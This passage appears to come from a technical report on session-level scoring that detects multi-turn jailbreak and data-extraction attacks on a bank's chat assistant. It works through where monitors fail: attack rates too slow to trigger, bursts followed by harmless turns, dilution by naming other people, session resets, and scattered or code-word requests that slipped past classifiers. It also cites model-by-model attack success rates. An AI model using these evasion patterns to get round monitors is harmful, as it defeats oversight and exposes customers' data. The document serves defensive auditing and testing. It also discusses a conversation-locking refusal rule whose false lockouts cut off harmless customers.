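| 0.5, then one harmless turn, repeated | 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 … 0.7, 1.0 | Turn 15 |
| 0.5, then two harmless turns, repeated | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 … | Never |

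A suspicious turn adds 0.3 to the sum and a harmless one subtracts 0.2. If the attacker sends one harmless turn after each suspicious one, the sum rises by 0.1 per pair and eventually sets off the alarm. With two harmless turns, the sum returns to zero before the next attempt. In general, if m harmless turns follow each turn of score a, the sum grows over time only if a is greater than (m + 1) × k. Attackers can also use bursts. Three turns of score 0.5 bring the sum to 0.9, and five harmless turns then return it to zero, so an attacker could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

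Other forms of decay have limits too. Suppose the bank multiplied the old score by 0.8 before adding each new turn score, and kept the alarm threshold at 1. Turns of 0.5 would now raise the alarm on turn 16 if two harmless turns separated them, but would never raise it if three did. Without any decay, harmless turns that score 0.05 each would raise a false alarm on turn 20.

Under any decay rule, attacks slower than a certain rate will therefore go undetected, and the deployer should state that rate. For the cumulative sum above, the bank could write that the score will not detect an attack whose turns each score 0.5 and are separated by at least two harmless turns. An auditor can check that statement by hand, and the person who accepts the residual risk can see specifically what they are accepting.

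The choice of k matters as much as the alarm level. In *Amplify, Don't Create*, a study of AI agents that process untrusted text, Corll (2026) set k at the median score of harmless events, which was between 0.43 and 0.45. A single event set off an alarm if it scored above 0.50, and an event that scored below k added nothing to the sum, however often the attacker repeated it. Accumulation could therefore help only with events that scored between k and 0.50. At k = 0.45, an event that scores 0.49 adds 0.04, so it would take 25 of them to reach a sum of 1. Corll concludes that accumulation can only amplify an existing difference between attacks and harmless events.

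*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) chooses what to add in a more principled way. It replaces sₜ − k with a *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of a turn score's frequency in attacks divided by its frequency in harmless chats. A turn score twice as common in attacks adds about 0.69, and one that is half as common subtracts about 0.69. For this version, Lorden's theorem guarantees, roughly, that no other rule with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay once the alarm level is high enough.

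The guarantee holds only if the amounts added to the score average below zero in harmless chats and above zero once an attack begins. An attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking turns breaks the second condition. Pratap and colleagues observed this, and their monitor raised no alarm during most of the successful attacks. A vendor that calls its score "provably optimal" should have to show that the condition holds for the deployer's traffic.

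*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts each turn's risk r into log-odds, ln(r ÷ (1 − r)), and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. Before the subtraction, a risk of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6, so one turn with a risk near 1 adds far more to the sum than several uncertain ones. When the sum is high but still below the alarm threshold, the system simulates eight three-turn continuations with typical attack messages and eight with harmless ones. It raises an early alarm if the two groups end far apart. The risk estimates come from a language model's internal activity, which the bank cannot read in its rented model.

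### Drift, disclosure and falling refusals

A cumulative sum cannot recover information that the turn scores leave out, so Mishra and colleagues measure three other things after each turn, using the conversation history.

To measure drift, a small language model converts the customer's stated purpose and a summary of the conversation so far into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The drift signal is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions. Half of that value goes into the final score. A customer who moves from fees to a lost card drifts innocently, while an attacker who stays on one topic hardly drifts. Mishra and colleagues call the signal weak but general.

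Accumulated disclosure is calculated from the assistant's replies. Software picks out people, organisations and places, and records which facts the assistant has revealed about each. Each fact is weighted by sensitivity: 0.05 if public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. For each person or organisation, the system multiplies the total weight revealed so far by the square of the share of facts revealed. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the highest possible total weight.

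Suppose the bank tracks four facts about a customer: town and branch (internal), the date of the last new card (confidential) and street address (restricted). The highest possible weight is 0.75. When the assistant has confirmed only the town, the signal is 0.10 × (1/4)² ÷ 0.75, or about 0.008. Confirming the branch raises it to 0.07, and confirming the card date raises it to 0.30, which is above the suggested warning level of 0.20. Confirming the address raises it to 1. Squaring the fraction of facts confirmed makes the signal rise late and steeply, which suits aggregation.

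Mentioning more people can dilute this score as well, because the sum covers everyone who comes up in the session. If the assistant's replies also named nine other customers but revealed nothing about them, the 0.30 would fall to 0.03. The bank could avoid this by taking the highest value for any one person.

The signal for falling refusals is meant to catch gradual conditioning. A classifier marks each reply as a refusal or not, and the system fits a straight line through the marks in a sliding window, six turns wide by default. A downward slope means the assistant is refusing less often. Mishra and colleagues note that the detector needs a full window after the decline begins, so it cannot respond in fewer than six turns. They first code a compliant reply as 1 and a refusal as 0, but then treat the same variable as an indicator of refusal. A deployer would have to fix this inconsistency,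 because following the first coding would produce a signal that falls when it should rise.

Mishra and colleagues combine the three signals, each rescaled to between 0 and 1:

session score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × falling refusals.

The rescaling turns a flat refusal trend into 0.5, so an uneventful session already starts with 0.10. The formula is also an average, which limits how far one high component can raise the score. With a drift value of 0.2 and a flat refusal trend, the bank's session scores 0.07 + 0.135 + 0.10 = 0.305 after the third disclosure, below the suggested warning level of 0.45. The score passes 0.45 only after the assistant has given out the address, when it jumps to 0.62. A separate alarm on disclosure would have sounded one step earlier. Mishra and colleagues use this formula only for diagnosis and rely on a trained model for detection.

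### Rereading the whole conversation

A system can also give the full transcript to a language model after every turn and ask for a verdict, instead of carrying a number forward. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the model receives an instruction, a written policy and the conversation in a single call. Markers separate the policy and the conversation from the instruction, which tells the model to treat both as data. Otherwise a user could type a message telling the model what to answer. The model returns a short reason, separate yes-or-no answers on the user's intent and on the content, and a confidence from 1 to 5, always in the same format. If either answer is yes, the conversation counts as a violation.

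Because this approach doesn't combine scores by formula, an attacker can't dilute the total, but the deployer has to find the slowest detectable attack by testing rather than calculation. Cost is probably less of an obstacle than it seems. Mishra and colleagues put a full-transcript verdict from a small commercial model at about $0.0003 and one to three seconds per session, and consider it undeployable even at moderate scale. For the bank's 100,000 monthly sessions, that would be $30 a month, or at most $240 if the model reread an eight-turn session after every turn. The delay and the need to send customers' conversations to another company seem like better reasons to hesitate.

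Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, combine rereading with a turn score. One prompt rates the current message from 1 to 5, another judges whether the history shows harmful intent, and a third judges whether the last reply might help an attacker. With R for the rating, the score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1) ÷ 4) × √(αH² + βP²).

H is a fixed positive number if the history looked unsafe at the previous turn and 0 otherwise, and P works the same way for the previous reply. The bracket reduces the weight of H and P as the current message's rating rises. They count in full at 1, half at 3, and not at all at 5, because a message rated 5 is alarming enough by itself. The system adds a penalty when F has risen over three turns. As written, the condition also covers three equal scores, so a harmless conversation with a constant score would incur the penalty too.

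Both verdicts come from the previous turn, so a reply that completes the harm reaches the user before the verdicts on it can affect the score. The method is also slower than most bank customers would tolerate for a question about a fee. On a single graphics card, it took about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with another, mostly to reread the conversation history.

Anthropic's newer classifiers also use context, though for a narrower purpose. The earlier version had one classifier for the user's input and another that examined only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past it by scattering a request across a long input, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. The replacement, an *exchange classifier*, first assesses the prompt. It then checks the reply in batches as the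 model generates it, each time in the context of the full conversation, so it can stop a reply halfway.

Running such a classifier on everything took a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a solution in which a *probe* of the model's internal activity, which needs little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges on for closer examination. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

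The classifier judges an exchange in context but keeps no running total of earlier judgements, so a bank should not mistake its output for a session score. Both attacks that Cunningham and colleagues illustrate fit into a single exchange. Their classifiers also target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a similar system run by the bank's provider will not stop a customer from extracting an address.

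### Learned sequence models

A learned sequence model processes the turns in order and outputs a probability that the session is an attack. Its developers train it on labelled conversations instead of writing the formula themselves, and it can learn combinations that a fixed formula would miss, such as drift that matters only when disclosure is also rising.

CRA-Net, a small model trained by Mishra and colleagues, receives eight numbers for each turn, including the three signals, the length of the reply, the position of the turn and the score from any existing message filter. It then updates an internal state and outputs a new probability. During training, every turn of an attack session is labelled "unsafe", even an innocent opening greeting, so the developers give later turns more weight. They also train the model not to rely on session length, because in one public dataset a detector could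 separate attacks from other sessions just by counting turns.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works from the text itself. One network condenses each message into a list of numbers, and a second compares these lists across the conversation and can also refer to individual words. This takes much less computation than processing the transcript as one long text.

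To reduce computation further, Hu and colleagues keep only the latest 24 messages, and at most 256 tokens (word fragments) of each. They count the user's message and the reply separately, so 24 messages are about 12 of the bank's turns. By turn 20, a false policy planted at turn 2 would be gone from the detector's input, though it might still be in the assistant's context. A good rule for any method is that the detector's input should reach back at least as far as the assistant's.

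The output also needs a definition. Hu and colleagues point out that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak when the user attempts one, and others only when the attempt succeeds. A score of 0.8 could therefore mean a probable attempt or a probable success, depending on the training data.

### Whose turns add up, and for how long

All these methods need a *unit of accumulation*, the set of turns that feeds one score. It could be all the turns in one conversation, from one logged-in user, or from an account that several people share. The narrower the unit, the easier it is to escape. With the bank's cumulative sum, three turns of 0.5 bring the score to 0.9. If the customer then waits 30 minutes, a new session begins at zero, and the customer can repeat this without ever raising an alarm. A score kept for each customer across sessions would raise the alarm on the fourth such turn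 if no harmless turns came in between.

Scoring each session separately would also have covered only pieces of the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. But scoring a whole account or user has other problems. On a joint account, one partner's odd messages would count against the other. People who ask about fees without logging in have no stable identity to attach a score to, and a determined attacker may use several identities.

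Some formulas are also unsuitable for long periods. In peak-plus-accumulation scoring, one turn of 0.5 keeps the score at 0.5 or more for as long as the unit lasts. That is reasonable within a conversation, but if the unit is a customer, every later conversation would start at 0.5 or more. The cumulative sum falls only when new turns arrive, so a customer who left with 0.9 in March would return with 0.9 in June. The bank could halve the score every 30 days, which would reduce it to about 0.11 by June, but it would then need to state its slowest detectable attack in days as well as turns. OpenAI's temporary safety summaries are one compromise.

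Memory also needs limits for technical reasons. For long sessions, Mishra and colleagues suggest tracking only the people and organisations that have the most sensitive disclosures or came up recently, and giving disclosures less weight as they age. Both measures save computing time, but a patient attacker can wait until earlier disclosures are dropped or count for less.

The system might reset the score when the customer opens a new window, when a member of staff dismisses an alarm, or when the bank installs a new version. Ma and colleagues take the strictest position. After one refusal, their system refuses everything else in the conversation. More attacks succeeded when they removed this rule, so attackers evidently try again after a refusal. They accept that the rule may be too conservative for general use. At a bank, it could lock out a customer over a clumsy phrase. Mishra and colleagues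 propose *hysteresis*, meaning that the score has to stay low for some time before the system lifts a restriction. For example, the bank might restrict a session when the score reaches 1 and lift the restriction only after five turns below 0.5.

### The ladder of responses

A first rise in the session score rarely justifies ending the conversation. Mishra and colleagues recommend four steps. The system first warns the user and asks what they are trying to do. It then adds friction, such as another identity check, before switching to a more cautious model or stricter instructions. If the risk persists, it ends the session and produces a record for auditors. Ma and colleagues use three levels. The system replies normally up to a score of 2.0, replies under safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

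A ladder lets the bank act early with little disruption. It could ask for a fresh identity check at 0.5, and at 1 remove the assistant's tools and alert a member of staff. An unnecessary identity check annoys a customer for a minute, whereas a false alarm at 1 takes up an employee's time. The early step also has a security drawback, because an attacker who receives a warning learns that the score has risen. Mishra and colleagues advise leaving thresholds and signal definitions out of explanations to users.

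The system's responses affect later scores, so the scoring rules have to cover those responses. If the message filter blocks a turn, the bank has to decide whether that turn still counts towards the session score. It probably should, because a customer repeatedly rewording a blocked request is a strong warning sign.

### What a written specification contains

A scoring specification should let any competent reader calculate the same score from the same conversation, but published descriptions often don't. The reversed refusal signal is one example, and the bonus for rising scores in Corll's peak-plus-accumulation formula is another. In one place the bonus applies when scores rise over any three consecutive turns, and in another only when they rise over the final three. A session whose scores rise and then fall could therefore score 0.2 higher under the first rule.

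The alarm rule can also be ambiguous about whether the sum must reach the threshold or exceed it. In the alternating pattern above, the sum reaches exactly 1.0 on turn 15. Pratap and colleagues' rule would stop the conversation then, while SAS would not signal until the sum exceeds the threshold on turn 17. A small rounding error could cause the same delay.

For the bank, a specification might contain the following entries:

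| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Customer messages, assistant replies and tool calls |
| Turn score | Name and version of the scorer; range 0 to 1; blocked turns count |
| Formula | Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 0.2), starting at 0, with turns in order of arrival |
| Alarm rule | Sₜ ≥ 1 after rounding to three decimals |
| Timing | The system updates the score before it releases a reply or runs a tool |
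| Unit | One session, which ends after 30 minutes without a message |
| Resets | At the end of a session, or when named staff dismiss an alarm |
| Memory | The sum covers the whole session; the scorer processes one turn at a time |
| Failure | If the scorer does not respond, the assistant loses its tools |
| Responses | Identity check at 0.5; no tools and a staff review at 1 |
| Slowest detectable attack | No alarm for turns of 0.5 with two harmless turns between them, or for three such turns per session |
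| Changes | Who may alter k, the thresholds, the scorer or the session boundary, and which tests must follow |

If the scorer times out and the software records a 0, the cumulative sum falls by 0.2, just as it would if the customer had said something harmless. Corll's detector in *Amplify, Don't Create* instead treats an event as suspicious whenever one of its components fails.

Corll also tested the written specification. Two new programs, written from the mathematics alone, reproduced the results to six decimal places. A different starting value would have changed the sum in 26 of 49 sequences. The data didn't test some other ambiguities, such as how to handle events that arrive out of order, so Corll had to construct special cases for them. The bank would need its own special cases, including a session that reaches exactly 1.0 and one in which the scorer fails halfway through.

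## Evidence that a session score detects attacks

An auditor can use the specification to recalculate the bank's session score for any conversation, but needs a separate test to find out whether attacks score higher than ordinary chats. The bank should describe that test in a *validation report*, including how it chose the conversations and which attacks the score missed.

### What goes into a validation report

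The test needs *labelled sessions*, which are complete conversations that someone has judged to be attacks or harmless. The bank should record who judged them, which policy they applied, and whether the conversations came from customers, paid testers or a language model. It should then divide the sessions into three groups: one for building the score, one for choosing the threshold, and a *held-out test set* that developers don't use until both are final. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the test results, those results will overstate how well the score works on new conversations.

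Near-copies of training conversations can also make a test set unreliable. Hu and colleagues removed any test conversation that matched a training conversation, shared at least two opening or closing turns with one, or had the same first or last user message as one. An auditor could ask the bank to run the same check.

*Recall* is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and *precision* is the share of alarms that are real attacks. Both depend on the threshold, as does the false positive rate. Researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but the bank has to run its score at one threshold. Its report should give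 recall and the false positive rate at that threshold and at several values on either side, along with how early the alarms came.

### Corll's test of a fixed formula

Corll tested the peak-plus-accumulation formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. The formula flagged 534 of the attacks (90.8% recall) and 121 of the harmless conversations (a 1.20% false positive rate), so its precision was 81.5%.

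Almost all the attacks were synthetic. Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts. The sentences came from four of the categories the detector looks for, which makes the test easier than real traffic. The harmless conversations are better evidence because 10,000 of them were real chats from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. But Corll kept only chats in which every turn was marked non-toxic, so some of the harmless chats that are hardest to distinguish from attacks may be missing.

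Corll also tested the formula on gradual-escalation attacks and social-engineering conversations from other datasets, and it detected none of them. These attacks use innocuous language, which pattern matching cannot recognise, so Corll treated them as out of scope and excluded them from the main results. The bank can't exclude them, because a customer who collects an address through polite questions is making this kind of attack. If half of the bank's hostile sessions were like that, recall would fall from 90.8% to about 45%. The bank could cite the 90.8% as evidence that the formula combines suspicious phrases well, but not that it detects multi-turn attacks in general, and it should report the 0% alongside it in its file.

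Corll reports tuning the formula on one set of conversations and testing it once on a separate, held-out 20%. But the chart of the tuning results shows the same number of attacks (588) and harmless conversations (10,066) as the test, with the same recall and false positive rate at the chosen setting. Either the chart is mislabeled or the two sets overlapped. An auditor would need to see which conversations were in each set.

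The chart shows what happens when one parameter changes, the number that multiplies the share of matching turns:

| Parameter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 77.4% | 1.11% |
| 0.400 | 89.8% | 1.19% |
| 0.450 (default) | 90.8% | 1.20% |
| 0.500 | 91.8% | 1.28% |
| 0.600 | 95.9% | 1.51% |

Raising the parameter from 0.375 to 0.400 lets the formula detect about 73 more attacks. Corll explains that when every turn matches a single category of weight 0.3, the session scores 0.3 plus the parameter. The score is therefore 0.675 at the lower setting, just below the threshold of 0.7, and exactly 0.7 at the higher one. Real attacks would probably vary more, so the jump partly reflects how Corll assembled the test. The bank could still miss all 73 or so at once if an employee raised the threshold from 0.70 to 0.76 to reduce false alarms, because these attacks score no more than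 0.75 at the default setting.

Corll chose 0.45 as the setting with the highest F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, at 85.9%, but the figures for 0.600 give an F1 of about 86.5%. The difference is small, and F1 is a poor basis for the bank's settings anyway, because it depends on how common attacks are in the test set.

### Base rates

Attacks made up 5.5% of Corll's test set, but the bank assumes that only 0.1% of its sessions are hostile. If p is the share of sessions that are attacks, then

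precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)).

With Corll's recall and false positive rate, the bank would get about 91 true alarms a month from its 100 hostile sessions and 1,199 false alarms from its 99,900 harmless ones. Precision would fall from 81.5% to about 7%, so staff would read about 14 flagged conversations for every attack they found. If only one session in 10,000 were hostile, precision would be below 1%. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, about one-thirteenth of Corll's, for half of the alarms to be real at the bank's assumed rate of one hostile session in 1,000.

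The effect is even larger for the detector that Hu and colleagues built at Zscaler, a security company. On 14,038 conversations, 41.7% of which were attacks, it had a recall of 92.1%, a false positive rate of 2.8% and a precision of 95.9%. At the bank, where attacks are much rarer, the same detector would raise 92 true alarms and about 2,800 false ones, a precision of 3%.

In other ways this is one of the better tests. Hu and colleagues included harmless conversations that resemble attacks, such as discussions of security testing and chats of more than 20 turns. They also compared their detector with Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that has since been superseded. Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. A version of their detector that averaged the turns caught 75.6% of attacks, so modelling the relationships between turns clearly helped on this test.

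The test has two limitations. More than half of the attacks were generated rather than taken from published datasets, and Hu and colleagues compared five network depths on the test set and reported the best one. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the five, so this choice probably inflated the result only slightly. The bank could cite the test as a reason to try such a detector, but would still need to test the detector on conversations about banking.

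### Detectors that only count turns

A detector can get a perfect result without using the content of the conversations if attacks always differ in length from the conversations they are compared with. Researchers call this a *length confound*. Mishra and colleagues found one in a public collection based on CoSafe, a dataset of multi-turn attacks. All 750 gradual attacks had three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations had one, so counting the turns gave an AUROC of 1.

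Mishra and colleagues' fixed-weight formula, which combines drift, disclosure and falling refusals, had an AUROC of 0.9999 on this collection. When they replaced the comparison conversations with 132 ordinary chats that also had three user turns, the AUROC fell to 0.083. The ordinary chats nearly always scored higher than the attacks, because the drift signal rises when people change the subject.

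Many of the original comparison conversations were also attacks, made directly in a single message. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that read the full transcripts, had an AUROC of only 0.66, perhaps because it recognised those direct attacks as harmful too. A detector that is better at recognising attacks could therefore get a lower AUROC than one that only counts turns.

An auditor can easily check for this by using the number of turns as the score and calculating the AUROC. If the result is well above 0.5, the bank cannot attribute its detector's performance to the content of the conversations. The same check works for message length or any other feature that shouldn't matter.

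### Harmless twins

Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 sessions with exactly eight user turns each, so that length could not distinguish attacks from harmless sessions. Half were attacks, divided equally among fragmentation, gradual conditioning and aggregation. The other half were harmless counterparts on matching topics. The researchers trained on 60% of the sessions, used 20% to set a threshold that caught 90% of attacks, and tested on the remaining 240.

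The fixed-weight formula did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.598, and flagged two-thirds of the harmless sessions. The overall figure is misleading because results varied widely by type of attack, with AUROCs of 0.985 on fragmentation, 1.000 on conditioning and 0.159 on aggregation. The harmless twins for aggregation were about famous people such as Marie Curie, so they contained more names and places than the attacks did, and the disclosure signal ranked them above the attacks. The bank should therefore report results for each type of attack separately.

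The learned model, CRA-Net, had an AUROC of 0.993 and flagged 0.8% of harmless sessions. Mishra and colleagues suspected that it had memorised stock phrases, because they had built the sessions from a small set of templates. They had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates and repeated the experiment. The AUROC fell to 0.829, and the model flagged 42.5% of harmless sessions. A second version, trained to ignore differences between attack types, had an AUROC of 0.919 on both sets but flagged 17.5% of the harmless sessions in the reworded set.

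Another variant, which lacked the disclosure and refusal signals, ranked every attack in the original test above every harmless session, for an AUROC of 1.000. But its scores were all bunched near 1 and its threshold lay below them, so it also flagged every harmless session. A bank that reported only the AUROC would not reveal that its system blocks every user.

The twins are good evidence that a learned model can detect something beyond length and topic. They don't justify using the model at the thresholds tested, because a 17.5% false positive rate would mean about 17,500 false alarms a month at the bank.

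### A signal that may not measure refusals

The signal for falling refusals relies on a list of typical refusal phrases. Mishra and colleagues compared this signal with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on 200 excerpts from their sessions. The two agreed on 11.5% of the excerpts, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. With agreement this low, a kappa of zero implies that at least one of the two gave nearly every excerpt the same label.

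This leaves the signal without independent support, though it doesn't prove the signal wrong, because Llama Guard judges whether content is unsafe, not whether the assistant refused. When Mishra and colleagues searched for the best fixed weights on a larger set of sessions, the best combination put 95% of the weight on this signal, falling refusals. The signal may have worked there because the generated conversations used predictable refusal phrases. A bank that wanted to use it could ask two employees to mark several hundred of its assistant's replies as refusals or not, then compare the signal with their answers.

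### Unfamiliar attacks and human writers

Mishra and colleagues also tested CRA-Net on each of three types of attack after training it only on the other two. It detected conditioning perfectly. It scored 0.447 on fragmentation, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.000 on aggregation, meaning that it gave every attack a lower score than every harmless session.

They then added two more types of attack. In one, the user gradually talks the assistant into playing a character with no restrictions. In the other, the user buries a harmful request among long, harmless messages. When they tested on each type in turn after training on the other four, the average AUROC was 0.628, but the scores for fragmentation and aggregation were still below 0.5. The researchers don't claim that the model can detect unfamiliar types of attack. A bank that uses the model should list the attack types in the training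 data and claim detection only for those.

CRA-Net did better on attacks from CoSafe that Mishra and colleagues describe as human-written. They combined 750 of these with 222 harmless chats of the same length from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. CRA-Net, trained only on generated sessions, had an AUROC of 0.919. Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, scored 0.997. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, although it had scored 0.996 on the generated sessions.

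The 0.919 suggests that some of what the model learned carries over to attacks by people, but it is much weaker evidence about the alarms. At the threshold Mishra and colleagues had set in advance, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. Catching 90% of the attacks would have required a new threshold that flagged 16.2% of the harmless chats. The attacks and the harmless chats also came from different collections, so differences in style may have helped CRA-Net tell them apart.

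The same results list a false positive rate of 100% for Qwen3Guard at 90% recall. That is incompatible with an AUROC of 0.997, which limits the rate to about 6% at most. The error may come from how the software handled tied scores. This discrepancy gives auditors good reason to ask for the raw scores.

### Harmless sessions from real users

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) showed how much a detector's test results depend on the harmless conversations used. They tested their detector on 537 human-written attacks and two sets of harmless conversations. The AUROC was 0.98 against 183 conversations written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.76 against 2,000 real WildChat conversations of about the same lengths as the attacks. The detector reads signals from inside the model, so the bank couldn't use it with a rented model, but the choice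 of harmless conversations matters when testing any score.

The threshold carried over even less well. A setting that flagged 8.74% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.85% of the real ones. At that rate, the bank would flag about 90,800 harmless sessions a month. The synthetic conversations were short, polished and on topic, while real people role-play, get upset and discuss sensitive subjects. Sheta and colleagues deliberately kept some WildChat conversations that contained jailbreak templates, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

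The results also suggest that scoring more history does not always help. On one model, scoring each message separately and taking the highest score gave an AUROC of 0.81, while scoring all the user's messages as one text gave 0.74. The order was reversed on a second model, where no setting did much better than guessing. On 149 successful attacks from Crescendo, an automated method that escalates gradually, the three-message version had an AUROC of 0.305, meaning it usually rated the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary chats.

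This doesn't refute cumulative scoring, because joining messages into one text is different from adding up turn scores. Ma and colleagues found strong evidence for cumulative scoring. When they removed the part of their system that reads the conversation history, successful attacks in one test rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. To show that its session score adds anything, the bank should still have to show that the score detects more attacks than the highest turn score does on the same test, at the same false positive rate.

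Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem with thresholds. With a threshold set on their generated sessions, the second version of their model flagged every ShareGPT conversation. Raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 reduced the false positive rate to zero. They recommend choosing thresholds this way, but they measured the zero on the same 1,000 conversations they used to set the new threshold, so it doesn't show how the threshold performs on new conversations. They also report that recall rose from 90% to 100% at the higher threshold, which is impossible if both figures come from the same model and sessions. The 90% may be the target from the earlier step and not a measurement.

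### Time to detection

An alarm that comes after the assistant has given out the address is useful for an investigation but doesn't protect the customer. Yan and colleagues therefore measure the *detection lead*, which is the turn of the first reply that at least two of three classifiers label harmful, minus the turn of the first alarm. Their detector runs before the model replies, so an alarm with a lead of zero is still just in time, but one with a negative lead is too late.

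Across three sets of attacks, the detector had an average warning lead of 1.06 to 1.20 turns, with false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five guard models that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.89 and −0.07 turns. Removing the cumulative sum from the detector increased its lead on the main dataset from 1.11 to 1.49 turns, but also raised its false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%.

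The reported false positive rates are probably too low. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations, and the researchers regenerated any in which one of the three classifiers flagged a turn. This removed the borderline cases that cause false alarms.

An average lead can also hide failures. If half of the alarms came three turns early and the other half came one turn late, the average lead would be one turn, even though half of the attacks had succeeded. The bank should report how many alarms came before the harmful reply or action, how many came after it, and how many attacks raised no alarm.

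The evidence also needs a clear definition of what was measured. Mishra and colleagues define time to detection in two ways, as the number of turns left before the attack begins and as the number left before the session ends. CRA-Net's average was 1.83 turns. The second definition is more plausible, because under the first the alarm would have come before there was anything to detect. Under the second definition, the average alarm in an eight-turn session would come at about turn six, which may be too late if the customer has most of the address by then.

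Ma and colleagues' system refused 18% of attacks at turn 1 on one model and 29% on another. For most of the other attacks it refused, the first refusal came at turn 2. This suggests that the attacks became suspicious quickly, and they acknowledge that slower attacks would be harder to detect. The bank could cite these figures only as evidence about fast attacks.

### The cost of blocking harmless customers

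The table applies published results to the bank's month of 100 hostile and 99,900 harmless sessions. The tests used different attacks and harmless conversations, so the table isn't a ranking.

| Detector and test | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corll, assembled attacks | 90.8% | 1.20% | 91 | 1,199 | 7.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, mixed sources | 92.1% | 2.8% | 92 | 2,797 | 3.2% |
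| Yan and colleagues, main dataset | 88.7% | 7.9% | 89 | 7,892 | 1.1% |
| Mishra and colleagues, CoSafe attacks, preset threshold | 20.7% | 1.8% | 21 | 1,798 | 1.1% |
| Sheta and colleagues, single messages, real harmless chats | 50.8% | 10% | 51 | 9,990 | 0.5% |

Even in the best row, the 1,199 false alarms would take employees about 200 hours a month to review, assuming ten minutes per conversation. Each false alarm also cuts off a customer's access to the assistant's tools, and that customer may be trying to report a stolen card. False alarms won't be spread evenly across subjects. Fraud victims have to describe fraud, so they may be flagged more often than people who ask about fees. The bank should therefore report false alarms by subject as well as overall.

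A low false positive rate for single messages can also become a high one for sessions. Ma and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals on single harmless prompts that look dangerous. With their defence, one model refused 12.4% of these prompts, up from 9.6% without it. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 cut the rate from nearly 100% to below 20%. But one refusal locks the rest of the conversation, and they didn't measure how often that happens to harmless users. If each turn has a chance f of a false refusal, independently of the others, the chance of being locked out within n turns is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 0.5%, the chance over eight turns is 3.9%, or about 3,900 harmless sessions a month at the bank.

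The bank can measure its own false positive rate before the score restricts any customer. It could run the score silently for a month and have staff read a random sample of the flagged sessions. This would give a realistic estimate of the workload and a threshold suited to its own customers. To measure recall, the bank also needs testers who attack the assistant on purpose, because the flagged sessions wouldn't show how many attacks the score had missed.

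## What the multi-turn tests should cover

Testers who attack the bank's assistant can vary so many things that they will never try every combination. A *coverage matrix* is a table that shows which combinations they tried, how they tried them, and which they left out. Without one, an auditor who reads that 500 attacks failed can't tell how many different approaches the testers used.

For a chat assistant, the matrix needs six axes: the attack strategy, the harm the attacker intends, the conversation's length, the language, the system's configuration, and the *entry point*, which is the route by which the attacker's text reaches the model. With five strategies, four harms, three lengths, three languages, two configurations and four entry points, the bank would have 1,440 combinations. Testing each one five times would take 7,200 conversations. The bank has to choose which combinations to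 test, and recent studies offer some help.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

For Cisco's May 2026 study, Conley and Chang attacked 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. Seven of the models show the range:

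| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

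Someone choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite on the single-prompt results would pick Gemini, but Nova Lite resisted far more of the multi-turn attacks. The single-prompt and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. The multi-turn rate was lower for three of those eight, all Amazon models.

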